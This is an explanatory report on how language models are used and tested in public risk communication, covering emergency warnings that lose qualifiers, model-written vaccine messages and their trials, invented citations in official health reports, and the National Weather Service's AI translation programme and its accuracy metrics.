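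People may react more strongly to false alarms when they can see each one. In a field experiment described in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who experienced false alarms lost confidence in the forecasts, did worse in later rounds of a game played for real rewards, and offered less money for a real forecast service. Unlike a farmer who sees each forecast fail, a family that sheltered from a tornado may never learn whether one touched down.

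This evidence gives officials little reason to hold back a justified warning. A missed warning can kill people, while the harm from a false alarm is disputed and probably small. It makes more sense to explain false alarms afterwards. Trainor and colleagues noted that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning has proved false, or why, and 35% of their respondents defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason. A follow-up message such as "The dam held because crews lowered the lake by six feet overnight" shows people that there was a good reason for the warning.

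### How models lose qualifiers

Qualifiers such as "may", "about" and "in two of the wells" are easy to drop when a model shortens a text, because the sentence still reads well without them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured a form of this omission by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles.

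The study looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, and each has an equivalent in a warning. Suppose a laboratory reports, "Tests on Tuesday found bacteria in two wells east of the river."

- "Tests found bacteria in wells east of the river" drops the number and seems to cover all the wells there.
- "Two wells east of the river contain bacteria" turns Tuesday's result into a statement about today.
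- "Residents east of the river should not drink well water" turns a finding into an instruction that the laboratory never gave.

When summarising 100 medical abstracts, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B broadened a conclusion in 57% to 73% of its summaries, depending on the prompt. The range was 48% to 61% for OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, 29% to 67% for the Chinese model DeepSeek, and 8% to 26% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were also tested on medical articles that experts had summarised for other doctors, and the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

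Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero cut the odds by 76%. An agency can't assume that telling a model to "be accurate" will help. A rule the agency can check, such as "keep every number and every 'may'", would probably work better.

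These rates overstate the danger in some ways. A change from past to present tense counted against a model even when it was harmless, and the older models turned a finding into a recommendation in only 0.5% to 5% of summaries. But for an agency, turning a finding into a recommendation is the worst of these changes, because people act on instructions.

All ten models are now out of date, so their scores are little help in judging a tool bought in late 2026. A buyer also can't assume that a newer model will do better, because most of the newer models in the test did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones. An agency can run its own version of the test in an afternoon by asking the tool to shorten 50 old situation reports and counting the qualifiers it drops.

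Readers vary widely in what they take "likely" to mean, as van der Bles and colleagues note. A model also has no fixed scale for probability words unless someone supplies one. It could turn an engineer's estimate of a 60% chance of failure into "may fail" in the phone alert, "is likely to fail" on the website and "is expected to fail" in the press statement. Residents who compare the three would reasonably think the danger was changing. The agency should choose the word once, in the form that holds the incident facts, and have software insert it in every version.

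### Risk messages told as stories

Gore, Ezell and colleagues (2024) think risk messages shouldn't start with probabilities. They argue in *Building a Domain Agnostic Framework for Efficient and Effective Risk Communication Messages* that scientists talk about risk in terms of probability and magnitude, while most people understand it through stories about people like themselves. They cite earlier studies in which messages with a hero, someone who tackles the problem, persuaded more people to protect themselves. Writing such messages by hand is slow, so they use a language model.

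Their messages have four parts: a definition of the hazard, a passage that introduces the characters, scientific information, and a passage in which the characters act. The reader can be cast as a victim, a hero, or a victim who becomes a hero. OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrites only the two passages about characters, using the reader's age, family, interests and values. This design is sensible because it keeps the model from changing the facts.

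It is unknown whether this works. The 2024 paper sets out hypotheses and a study plan but reports no results. Under the plan, each participant reads five messages about each of three hazards (floods, phishing and mass shootings) and rates from 0 to 100 how far they would follow the advice.

A vivid story can also obscure how likely a hazard is, and these messages deliberately omit that likelihood. They use what Gore and colleagues call "certainty language", which presents the hazard as something that will happen at an unknown time. Readers of the shooting message learn that many residents worry about being killed and that attacks end within 10 to 15 minutes, but not how rare attacks are. They could become much more frightened without understanding their risk any better.

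Personal details can also change the advice, as in the sample message for an invented 18-year-old woman. The fixed text defines a shooter as someone who attacks people in a confined place, but because GPT-4 was told that she liked the outdoors, it added that attacks could occur outdoors. The fixed text advises tackling the attacker only as a last resort. Because she liked exercise, the model added that she could summon her "physical strength to do it". The team planned to read every message before sending it, but only to remove offensive language, so they would not have removed either addition.

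A story can include the odds. One of the team's hazards is flooding in parts of Virginia where the chance of a flood is 1% a year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A leaflet could describe a neighbour who raised her furnace off the basement floor, and add that each home on her street has about a one-in-four chance of flooding before a 30-year mortgage is paid. Stories like this suit leaflets and web pages that people read long before a flood. A phone alert has room to describe the water vividly, but not to tell a story about a neighbour.

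### A hedge lost in shortening, and restored

Suppose that the county's engineers send this invented report to the sheriff's office:

> Engineers found a leak in Mill Creek Dam at 2:10 pm. They estimate about a 60% chance that the dam will fail tonight and do not yet know whether lowering the lake will stop the leak. If the dam fails, water could reach homes between the creek and Oak Street in 15 to 40 minutes. People there should leave now for ground higher than the top of City Hall, taking medicines and pets. Main Street is closed at the bridge. The county will give its next update by 6 pm.

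An official asks a model to cut it to 360 characters. A plausible bad result, at 317 characters, would be:

> Mill County Sheriff: Engineers have found a leak and MILL CREEK DAM WILL FAIL tonight. Water will reach homes between the creek and Oak Street in 40 minutes. LEAVE this area NOW. Go to ground higher than the top of City Hall. Take medicines and pets with you. Main Street is closed at the bridge. Next update by 6 pm.

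The draft reads well and contains all five parts of a complete warning. But it states a 60% chance as a certainty, so if the dam holds, the sheriff will have told the whole town something false. Worse, it changes "15 to 40 minutes" to "40 minutes", and a father who is ten minutes away might decide he can still drive home for the dog. A check that every number in the draft also appears in the report would miss this error, because 40 appears in both.

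The official can restore both qualifiers and still stay within the limit, at 347 characters:

> Mill County Sheriff: MILL CREEK DAM MAY FAIL tonight (about a 60% chance). If it does, water could reach homes between the creek and Oak Street in as little as 15 minutes. LEAVE this area NOW. Go to ground higher than the top of City Hall. Take medicines and pets. Main Street is closed at the bridge. Do not wait for the next update, due by 6 pm.

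The doubt about lowering the lake goes on the county's web page, since it doesn't affect what anyone should do. Software could have flagged the bad draft by listing every "may", "could", "about" and range in the report and asking the official to confirm each one the draft omitted. Even the 90-character version has room for the most important qualifier, because "MAY FAIL" is one character shorter than "WILL FAIL".

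## Drafting public health advice during an outbreak

Outbreak advice has to work for months while scientists are still learning how the disease spreads, whereas an evacuation alert gives one urgent instruction and may be out of date by morning. Health agencies also have to persuade people, because they often ask them to do something tiresome or frightening, such as staying away from relatives or accepting a new vaccine. They therefore have to explain their reasons and correct themselves publicly when the evidence changes. Over those months, old advice can reappear at many points.

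### What a model could draft in each CERC phase

The CDC's CERC framework divides a crisis into four phases: preparation, initial, maintenance and resolution. Older versions add evaluation as a fifth. The jobs in this table are suggestions, not part of the framework.

| Phase | What a model could draft | What staff must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Question-and-answer pages for likely diseases, with blanks for the details | Medical facts, and reactions from residents |
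| Initial | A first statement from a short list of confirmed facts | Which facts are confirmed, and when the next update will come |
| Maintenance | Revised advice, answers to common questions, versions for schools and care homes | Whether each instruction still stands, and why any have changed |
| Resolution | Notices that end restrictions, and a plain account of the response | Evidence that the risk has fallen, and an honest list of mistakes |
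| Evaluation (older versions) | A summary of public comments and staff reports | A judgement of what went wrong |

The CDC lists what a first statement should contain, and an agency could put that list straight into a prompt. *Era of Generalist Conversational Artificial Intelligence to Support Public Health Communications* (Sezgin and Kocaballi, 2025) summarises the list as CERC's usual empathy, clear actions and honesty about unknowns, plus an explanation of what the authorities are doing and why, a promise of further updates, and directions to reliable information. The paper proposes a system in which a model writes replies from vetted CDC information and a second program ensures that every reply includes something the reader can do. The second program could confirm that a reply contains an instruction, but it would need the current guidance to tell whether the instruction is right.

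Maintenance usually lasts longest and produces the most text. During this phase, the agency also receives questions that show what its pages have failed to explain. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, collected 16,950 questions from Chinese parents about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Two public health experts sorted the questions by hand. Almost 24% concerned safety and side effects, and 89% of the parents who used the chatbot asked about that topic at least once. During an outbreak, a model could sort questions this way every evening and draft an answer to the most common new one for a doctor to correct.

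### Reversing the advice on masks

Early in 2020, the CDC advised people who felt well not to wear masks against COVID-19. On February 29, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged the public to stop buying them, saying that masks didn't stop the general public from catching the virus and that a shortage would endanger health workers. On April 3, the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in places where people could not easily keep their distance. By then, studies had shown that people could spread the virus before they felt ill.

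An announcement of the change could have read like this invented draft:

> On April 3, we changed our advice on masks. We now recommend that you wear a cloth face covering in grocery stores, pharmacies and other public places where it is hard to stay 6 feet from others. Before, we advised people who felt well not to wear a mask. We changed this because new studies show that people can spread the virus before they feel ill, and that some never have symptoms. You could infect someone without knowing it. We do not yet know how much cloth coverings reduce the spread. Cover your nose and mouth, and still keep 6 feet from others. Do not put a covering on a child under 2 or on anyone who has trouble breathing. Please leave surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers, who are short of them.

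The draft acknowledges the old advice in its first paragraph because people who remembered it from February would otherwise have two contradictory instructions from the same government and no way to tell which was wrong. The last sentence is also important because the shortage had not ended and people still needed to know which masks to leave alone.

A model can write an announcement of changed advice if staff give it the old advice, the new advice and the reason for the change. Without the reason, it will probably supply its own. In April 2020, for example, the CDC recommended face coverings mainly because they might stop wearers from infecting other people, but a model that wasn't told this might write "Masks protect you from the virus" because it sounds natural.

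Suppose a county official had asked a model on April 4 for a leaflet on staying safe, without giving it any documents. If the model's training text ended in March, it would have included the old advice many times but not the new advice. The model would have told healthy people not to wear masks as confidently as it told them to wash their hands.

Training a model on later text helps, but the old pages are still in the training data. In May 2021, the CDC told fully vaccinated Americans that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places. In July, it asked them to put masks back on wherever the virus was spreading widely. The training data for a model trained the following year would have included all of these instructions, and the model could repeat any of them in answer to a question that didn't mention a date.

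A model that searches for documents can make the same error and cite an official source for it. Search software generally looks for passages that resemble the question, so an outdated page still on the county's website, titled "Should I wear a mask?", may match better than the CDC's new announcement. The model would then repeat the withdrawn advice and cite the county, and a reviewer who checked the citation would find that advice on the page.

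The agency can prevent much of this by keeping its approved statements in one library and giving each a start date, an end date and a link to whatever replaced it. Software should remove expired statements before the model writes ordinary advice. When the model is announcing a change, the software should also supply the old statement, clearly marked as withdrawn. After every reversal, staff also have to find the old instruction in leaflets, posters and partners' websites. A model could help because it can recognise "healthy people don't need masks" and "masks are only for the sick" as the same advice, which a keyword search might miss.

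### The first tests of model-written vaccine messages

Researchers first tested vaccine messages written by a large language model when the models were much worse than they are now. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose training text ended in 2019 and so contained nothing about COVID-19. One of GPT-3's messages said that US regulators had approved a nasal spray called the "CAIV-19 vaccine", but no such vaccine existed.

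Simple instructions produced 30 messages, of which the researchers judged 4 usable without changes. Adding two real public health messages as examples produced 52 messages, of which 16 were usable. With the examples, the share of relevant messages rose from 40% to 88.5%, but the share of accurate messages fell from 73.3% to 57.7%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the scoring rule counted a message with no facts as accurate, so a model that wrote more about COVID-19 had more chances to be wrong.

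The researchers then picked ten of the usable messages to represent the model's best work and compared them with ten from the CDC. Each of 852 people recruited online read one message without knowing who had written it. They rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued, and reported more positive attitudes to vaccination after reading them.

This result supports using a model to produce many drafts from which people choose a few. It doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote better than the CDC, because the researchers had discarded the model's failures but hadn't filtered the CDC's messages in the same way. The researchers also did the checking themselves, without a separate medical panel. In a further experiment, people trusted messages less when they were labeled as written by AI.

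Later comparisons gave mixed results. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, GPT-4's messages were significantly more persuasive than human ones on 4 of 17 factors, including worries about side effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. AI and human persuaders did equally well at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing their intentions.

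### Trials that measured intention and behaviour

Newer trials compare models with agencies' existing material. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a short story unrelated to health, a second read a patient guide written by experts, a third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had adapted to their age and gender, and a fourth talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot. Before and afterwards, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year.

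Compared with the story, the single AI message raised the intention to have a stool test by 12.9 points, the chatbot by 13.8 and the expert guide by 7.5. Researchers often express such gains as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, adjusted for people's earlier answers, was 21.5 points, so *d* was 12.9 ÷ 21.5 = 0.60 for the AI message and 7.5 ÷ 21.5 = 0.35 for the guide. For colonoscopy, which is more unpleasant and harder to arrange, neither form of AI did better than the guide. The chatbot took people about three minutes longer than the single message, with no detectable benefit.

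Software generated and delivered these messages without prior expert approval or the researchers' involvement. Two clinicians each read a separate sample of 50 outputs and found all 100 accurate and appropriate. That is a good result for unedited text, but finding no errors in a sample of 100 is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, which would matter in a message to a million people.

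The model did worse when compared with official web pages about the HPV vaccine. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. One group received nothing. The other three spent at least three minutes reading their own government's pages, using a GPT-4o chatbot that wrote in its usual style, or using one that kept its replies short and conversational. Both chatbots were given each parent's main reason for not having the child vaccinated.

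| Group | Gain in intention at once (*d*) | Gain over no message after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government pages | 0.53 | Yes (*d* = 0.17) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot, conversational | 0.33 | None detected |

None of the approaches tested raised the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who led the research, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". The trial may still slightly overstate the pages' effect, since few hesitant parents would choose to read one for three minutes. But 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey and left before rating their intentions, compared with 9 in the group that read the pages.

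Hou and colleagues found that access to a chatbot changed parents' behaviour. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to receive either a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks or only the usual local vaccine promotion, and their final analysis included 2,671 parents. In the chatbot group, 92 of 1,294 parents (7.1%) had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the other group. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional (49.1% compared with 17.6%).

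Most of the 92 were appointments, because the most popular vaccine was scarce. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with 1 in the other group. The chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, while the other parents got nothing comparable, so the reminders may explain some of the difference. A weekly text message linking to a good web page might have worked as well.

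The Chinese chatbot came closest to giving expert-checked advice. It took its facts from a database drawn from Chinese health authorities, and public health experts had verified every entry. Six local health professionals and 20 parents tried it for two weeks before the trial. But it composed each reply during the conversation, so the experts had not approved the wording. The British and North American chatbots had no such database, and nobody could approve their replies in advance either.

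These trials give an agency with a good web page little reason to replace it with a chatbot. The results are more encouraging for single messages, which an expert could correct before anyone reads them. No trial tested expert-corrected messages from a recent model, and none followed people through a reversal in official advice like the one on masks. The best models of late 2026 are also well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and may persuade people better, though they can't shorten the wait for a vaccine.

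### Testing drafts on simulated readers

During an outbreak, an agency can't wait 45 days to find out whether this week's advice works. It could use a model to simulate a thousand residents and predict how they would respond to two drafts. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested this idea on two field experiments that had raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Administrative records confirmed who got the vaccine.

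After training on a pilot portion of each experiment, the models could reproduce the vaccination rate in each group. When the questionnaire had asked about attitudes, they could also predict who was likely to get vaccinated. But they could not reproduce how much the interventions had changed people's behaviour, which an agency needs to know when choosing between two drafts. They also did not make the estimates more precise than a simple statistical calculation based on four survey questions did.

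Simulated readers may still help an agency find confusing sentences. To learn whether a draft persuades anyone, the agency would do better to show it to 20 real people from the group it most needs to reach. That is too few for a reliable percentage, but they can explain what puts them off.

### Official health documents with invented references

Long advice pages often cite research, and a model can make up a reference as easily as a street name. It can combine a real scientist, a real journal and a likely title into a citation for a paper that does not exist.

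In May 2025, the US administration's Make America Healthy Again commission released a report on children's health with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the cited studies didn't seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper on teenagers' anxiety that the report attributed to her. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's tools leave. The White House blamed formatting problems, and officials corrected the report. The marker is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot for the references, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the rest of the report.

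A health staffing plan that the consultancy Deloitte prepared for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also came out in May 2025. That November, a local news site, The Independent, reported that the plan contained at least four false references. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations and not to write the plan.

Neither document was outbreak advice, and reviewers had far more time to check both than they would have for a statement written in the first week of an epidemic. The errors still got through, perhaps because a long list of references looks like proof that someone has already done the checking. Even if a vaccine leaflet is right about every risk, citing one nonexistent study gives critics an easy reason to question whether the agency made up anything else.

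Software can catch most wholly invented references by looking up each title and identifying number, but a person has to open each source to catch real papers that don't support the sentence citing them. It is safer to stop the model from writing references. Staff can attach them to the approved statements in the agency's library, and software can copy them unchanged into the finished page.

### Whether these tools deepen mistrust

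Joseph, Jose and Jose (2025) argue in *The generative illusion* that chatbots could spread false health information and weaken trust in doctors, especially in poorer countries where people have few other sources of advice. A chatbot writes so fluently that people take it for an authority. It may recommend garlic for blood pressure one day and say there is no evidence for it the next. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, it may summarise "both sides" and make a false claim look respectable.

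These dangers are plausible, though the article is an opinion piece and reports no new experiment. They also arise mostly when nobody reviews the answer before the patient reads it. An agency could instead have a model draft a single page, as with Cal Fire's packing advice, and have a specialist remove any false balance before publication. Joseph and colleagues accept much of this, since they recommend tools that let clinicians write answers with a model and correct its mistakes. Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026), in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, also treat tailored messages and public chatbots as separate uses with different risks.

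In the bowel cancer trial, the chatbot raised intentions more among participants with less trust in the CDC. This is a little evidence that chatbots don't always work best for people who already trust the authorities. However, Sehgal and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, so it could be chance.

The reply to the critics holds only if the expert reads the draft carefully. A focus-group study shows why this matters. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) brought together ten American public health professionals and ten people who had looked for health information online. Separate groups discussed vaccines, opioid addiction and violence between partners. In the opioid sessions, the researchers showed a model's answer about long-term opioid use for chronic pain, which stressed the benefits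 and played down the risks. One professional thought it was perhaps the most positive account of the subject she had ever seen, but no member of the public objected to it.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the participants' worries into 11 risks under four headings. The last column here is a judgement about agency drafts, not one of their findings.

| Heading | Risks | Do they apply to a draft that experts check? |
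|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Poor support in a crisis; reinforced prejudice; new barriers to seeking help | Partly, because a leaflet can repeat a prejudice |
| Human-centred care | Less trust in doctors and support networks; missed chances to offer help; impersonal care | Mainly through cold wording |
| Information ecosystems | Worse information; weaker critical thinking; unequal access | Yes, if reviewers miss errors |
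| Technology accountability | Unclear rules and standards; breaches of privacy | Yes, especially if staff enter details of patients |

The list is useful for planning a review, but it can't show how common any of these harms are. The researchers asked 20 people to imagine what might go wrong, and most of the discussion was about people who consult chatbots directly.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) covers the agencies' side with a larger panel. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymous surveys and each round builds on the last. Of the 171 people invited, 54 from 27 countries took part in the first round, split almost equally between scholars and communication professionals. They answered open questions about opportunities, risks and responsible use. The researchers grouped the answers, and in the second round 34 of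 the experts chose the three most important items in each category. Both rounds took place between May and July 2024.

The experts' answers produced seven principles. Of the 34 experts, 20 put equity in their top three, 20 chose transparency, 18 safety, 14 human-centricity (putting people's needs and values first), 12 privacy, 12 accountability and 6 leadership. Safety still ranked above transparency because a first choice counted three times as much as a third. The study set no threshold for consensus on the list, though the researchers report no significant disagreement when they invited comments on the first round.

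The experts saw producing and distributing content as AI's most valuable use, and 15 of the 34 put it in their top three. They rated a loss of public trust as the most important future problem to address, at 4.74 out of 5. Nearly half of the original panel described their knowledge of AI as basic, so the ranking is better evidence of what people in the field worry about than of what will happen. Accountability may deserve a higher rank. Mahl and colleagues took it to mean defining who is responsible for what and setting consequences for failure. An agency could begin by naming the person who must open every reference in a draft.

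## Translating warnings and adapting them to different audiences

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. These people must wait for a translation even when the English alert is perfect. The translation can introduce new mistakes, and the official who approved the English cannot read it to catch them. The National Weather Service has been building an AI translation system since 2021, and some problems have already appeared.

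### The Spanish word for "warning"

In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas. Many residents spoke only Spanish, and Spanish-language radio had translated "warning" literally, as *aviso*. According to NOAA, an *aviso* is more like a parent's advice than an official call to act. Nobody can tell how many people a better translation would have saved from such a violent tornado.

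In 2021, the Weather Service and FEMA were still using *aviso*. That year, Trujillo-Falcón, Gaviria Pabón and colleagues surveyed 1,050 Spanish speakers and 1,550 English speakers in the United States for *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022). American forecasters issue a tornado "watch" when a tornado is possible and a "warning" when one is imminent. Given a description of a watch, 66% of the English speakers identified it correctly, compared with 38% of the Spanish speakers. Nearly half of the Spanish speakers thought it was a warning.

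The Spanish speakers also rated how urgent six words sounded, and found *aviso* less urgent than many of the alternatives. *Advertencia*, which the Weather Service used for a less serious "advisory", sounded more urgent than the agency's words for both "watch" and "warning". The researchers recommended *vigilancia* for a watch and *alerta* for a warning.

Participants rated the words on their own, and a full alert that says "take shelter now" might make up for a mild first word. The survey also reached few people who most need a translation, since only 3% of its Spanish-speaking participants spoke no English, compared with 8% of Spanish speakers nationally. Still, the survey found a problem that better translation software won't solve, because *aviso* is a correct translation of "warning". A model trained on old bulletins will keep producing it until someone who knows the readers chooses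 another word.

### How forecasters trained the system

The Weather Service's office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has worked in two languages since the mid-1960s, and volunteers at other offices formed translation teams in 2014. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Binary to Bilingual*, the programme's own account of its work, that bilingual forecasters had to translate as well as forecast. Offices also chose different Spanish words for the same thing.

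In 2021, the agency tried a Google translation tool and concluded that it needed outside help to build a national system. It chose LILT, a translation company, and ran a nine-month pilot with the San Juan forecasters on three kinds of hurricane bulletin. LILT's model was first trained on bulletins the San Juan office had translated between 2017 and 2020. It then drafted each new translation for a forecaster to correct. When the forecaster changed a word, the model immediately revised the rest of the sentence to fit.

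A second reviewer approved each finished Spanish sentence, and the software stored it. The next time exactly the same English sentence appeared, the software inserted the approved Spanish instead of translating it again. As the store grew, forecasters could concentrate on new sentences.

Spanish speakers elsewhere may not understand some words used in Puerto Rico. The San Juan office called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, a word that Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise, so the national model uses *tormenta eléctrica*. LILT's linguists checked about 44,000 sentences of old San Juan translations and removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar faults. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters still correct a selection of texts on different seasons and hazards every month to keep the models up to date.

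The National Weather Service uses a faster process for urgent warnings, in which nobody reads the translation before it is published. After a forecaster issues the English text, software translates it automatically and the translation appears on a public website, according to the agency's *About NWS Product Translations*. MeriTalk reports that the translation takes about a minute.

Readers can rate each translation thumbs up or thumbs down, and a person reviews those rated thumbs down. The site shows the English beside the translation, so a bilingual reader can spot mistakes. But someone who reads only Vietnamese can't compare the two, and may act on a warning that names the wrong road before discovering the mistake.

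The programme has grown since the website opened in October 2023, though its documents don't agree on how far.

| Date | Local offices taking part | Languages besides English |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | About 12 | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Samoan |
| June 2025 | 30 | The same four, plus French |
| December 2025 | 36 | The same five |
| 2026 | 31 | Up to 12 |

The first row comes from the National Weather Service's *NWS Brownsville/Rio Grande Valley is Improving Messaging to Spanish Language Communities!* and the last from a poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*. The two later counts may have used different definitions, so the fall from 36 to 31 doesn't prove that five offices left.

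The National Hurricane Center has gone furthest in adopting AI translation. Since the 2025 season, it has officially issued AI-translated Spanish versions of five kinds of bulletin, including its public advisories. Online platforms can still introduce errors after an agency publishes a correct translation. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated one of the centre's Spanish posts back into English and rendered *marejada ciclónica* (storm surge) as "cyclonic dizziness".

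### What "above 95%" accuracy means

Bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating a bulletin. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, Trujillo-Falcón says an AI system now takes 5 to 7 minutes for some bulletins, "with accuracy scores above 95%". Both figures come from the San Juan pilot.

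| | Tropical weather outlook | Public hurricane advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Time before LILT | 10–30 minutes | 45–60 minutes |
| Time in 2022 | 2–5 minutes | 10–15 minutes |
| Time in 2023 | 2–3 minutes | 5–7 minutes |
| Accuracy score before training (estimated) | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy score in 2022 | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy score in 2023 | 99% | 99% |

The time saved on translation is large, even after counting the forecaster's corrections. Advice that arrives 40 or 50 minutes sooner could matter more to a Spanish speaker packing the car before a hurricane than any time saved by drafting faster in English.

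The accuracy score is LILT's own measure, Word Prediction Accuracy, which shows how closely the model's predicted words matched the forecaster's final words. A score of 99% would mean the forecaster changed roughly five words in a 500-word advisory. Like HTER, which measures an expert's edits, it doesn't distinguish a stylistic change from a correction to the name of the coast about to flood, and it improves when the forecaster misses an error.

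LILT doesn't calculate this score for the automatic route, because nobody corrects those translations. The figure covers two kinds of Spanish hurricane bulletin that forecasters had edited, so it isn't evidence about an unedited tornado warning in Vietnamese.

### How a high score can hide a dangerous error

To check the automatic translations, the Weather Service has a second model translate each one back into English, and software compares the result with the original. This lets forecasters who speak only English look for changes in meaning. The software also calculates several scores, including BLEU and chrF++.

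BLEU counts how many short runs of words in one text also appear in another. Let *p*₁ be the share of single words that match, *p*₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

The brevity penalty lowers the score if the text is shorter than the one it should match, and otherwise equals 1. Software usually multiplies the result by 100.

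chrF++ compares runs of up to six letters as well as single words and pairs of words, so it gives some credit when only a word's ending differs. It combines *P*, the share of the new text's runs that appear in the original, with *R*, the share of the original's runs that appear in the new text:

chrF++ = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*)

The usual value of β is 2, which gives more weight to *R* and so to anything the translation left out.

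Suppose the county below the leaking dam sends this warning: "Water from the dam will reach Oak Street within the hour so leave now and go north." The translation mistakenly tells people to go south, and translating it back into English reproduces the original except for that word. Of the 17 words, 16 match, as do 15 of the 16 two-word runs, 14 of the 15 three-word runs and 13 of the 14 four-word runs. Multiplying those fractions gives 13/17, whose fourth root is 0.935, so the BLEU score is 93.5. The chrF++ score is about 93. Under the Weather Service's benchmarks, a score above 50 on either measure is good.

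Suppose another translation is correct, but translating it back into English gives "Go north immediately because water from the dam will get to Oak Street in under an hour." Its BLEU score is only 28, so an agency that published the higher-scoring translation would send people towards the water.

The Weather Service found a similar weakness with a real phrase. Its model's Spanish translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" matched a human translator's exactly, but translating it back into English produced "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". That scored 6.6 on BLEU and just under 30 on chrF++, both "bad" by the agency's benchmarks. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues note that such scores are unreliable for very short texts. The agency now relies mainly on BLEU and COMET. COMET uses a trained model to compare meanings, and its scores usually match human judgments more closely.

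Translating back can also hide a poor word choice. *Aviso* would probably return as "warning" and match the original, even though it sounds too mild to readers. Scores like these are useful for finding which languages or bulletins need attention among thousands of texts. For a single warning, a bilingual reader will learn more by spending a minute checking the directions, times, numbers and every "not".

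### The lapse in 2025 and the audit

The Weather Service's contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and the translations stopped. The agency confirmed the pause to PBS News (Kemp, 2025, *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*). On April 24, NOAA announced that the translations would resume by April 28 (Eos, 2025, *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice*). MeriTalk attributes the delay to a new rule that required a department-level review of every NOAA contract worth more than $100,000.

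The translation software had not failed, but the National Weather Service could not easily return to manual translation. It had replaced that method because it took too much labour, according to the Associated Press' *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*. Grist saw an internal memo saying that radio translations had stopped across the southern region, home to 77 million people, and that the agency did not plan to return to its previous method. In *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts* (2025), published by the Office of Rep. Barragán, members of Congress welcomed the restart but called the risk from such lapses unacceptable.

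An agency that automates translation therefore needs a way to continue translating without its supplier. For example, it could store its approved sentences in a file it owns and pay bilingual staff to stay in practice.

Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* reports that the annual contract fell from about $1 million to $600,000 when the service was restored. The agency kept its five languages but was less able to improve the existing models and could not start developing models for other languages before April 2026. Training a model for a new language takes about three months.

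In a January 2026 audit, GAO concluded that AI could play a key role in making weather information more accessible, but that the Weather Service had no measurable goals for the project, no statement of its needs and no up-to-date plan. NOAA agreed to write one. Officials told the auditors they hadn't planned further ahead because they didn't know how the project would fit with other work, such as a redesign of the agency's website. They had requested no 2026 funding for the project while they awaited guidance on an executive order that made English the country's official language.

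The auditors also found that the translations were hard to find. They were not on the agency's main website or its local forecast pages, so people had to know about a separate site and work through several menus. A phone alert would reach people without any searching, but the AI translations don't go to phones.
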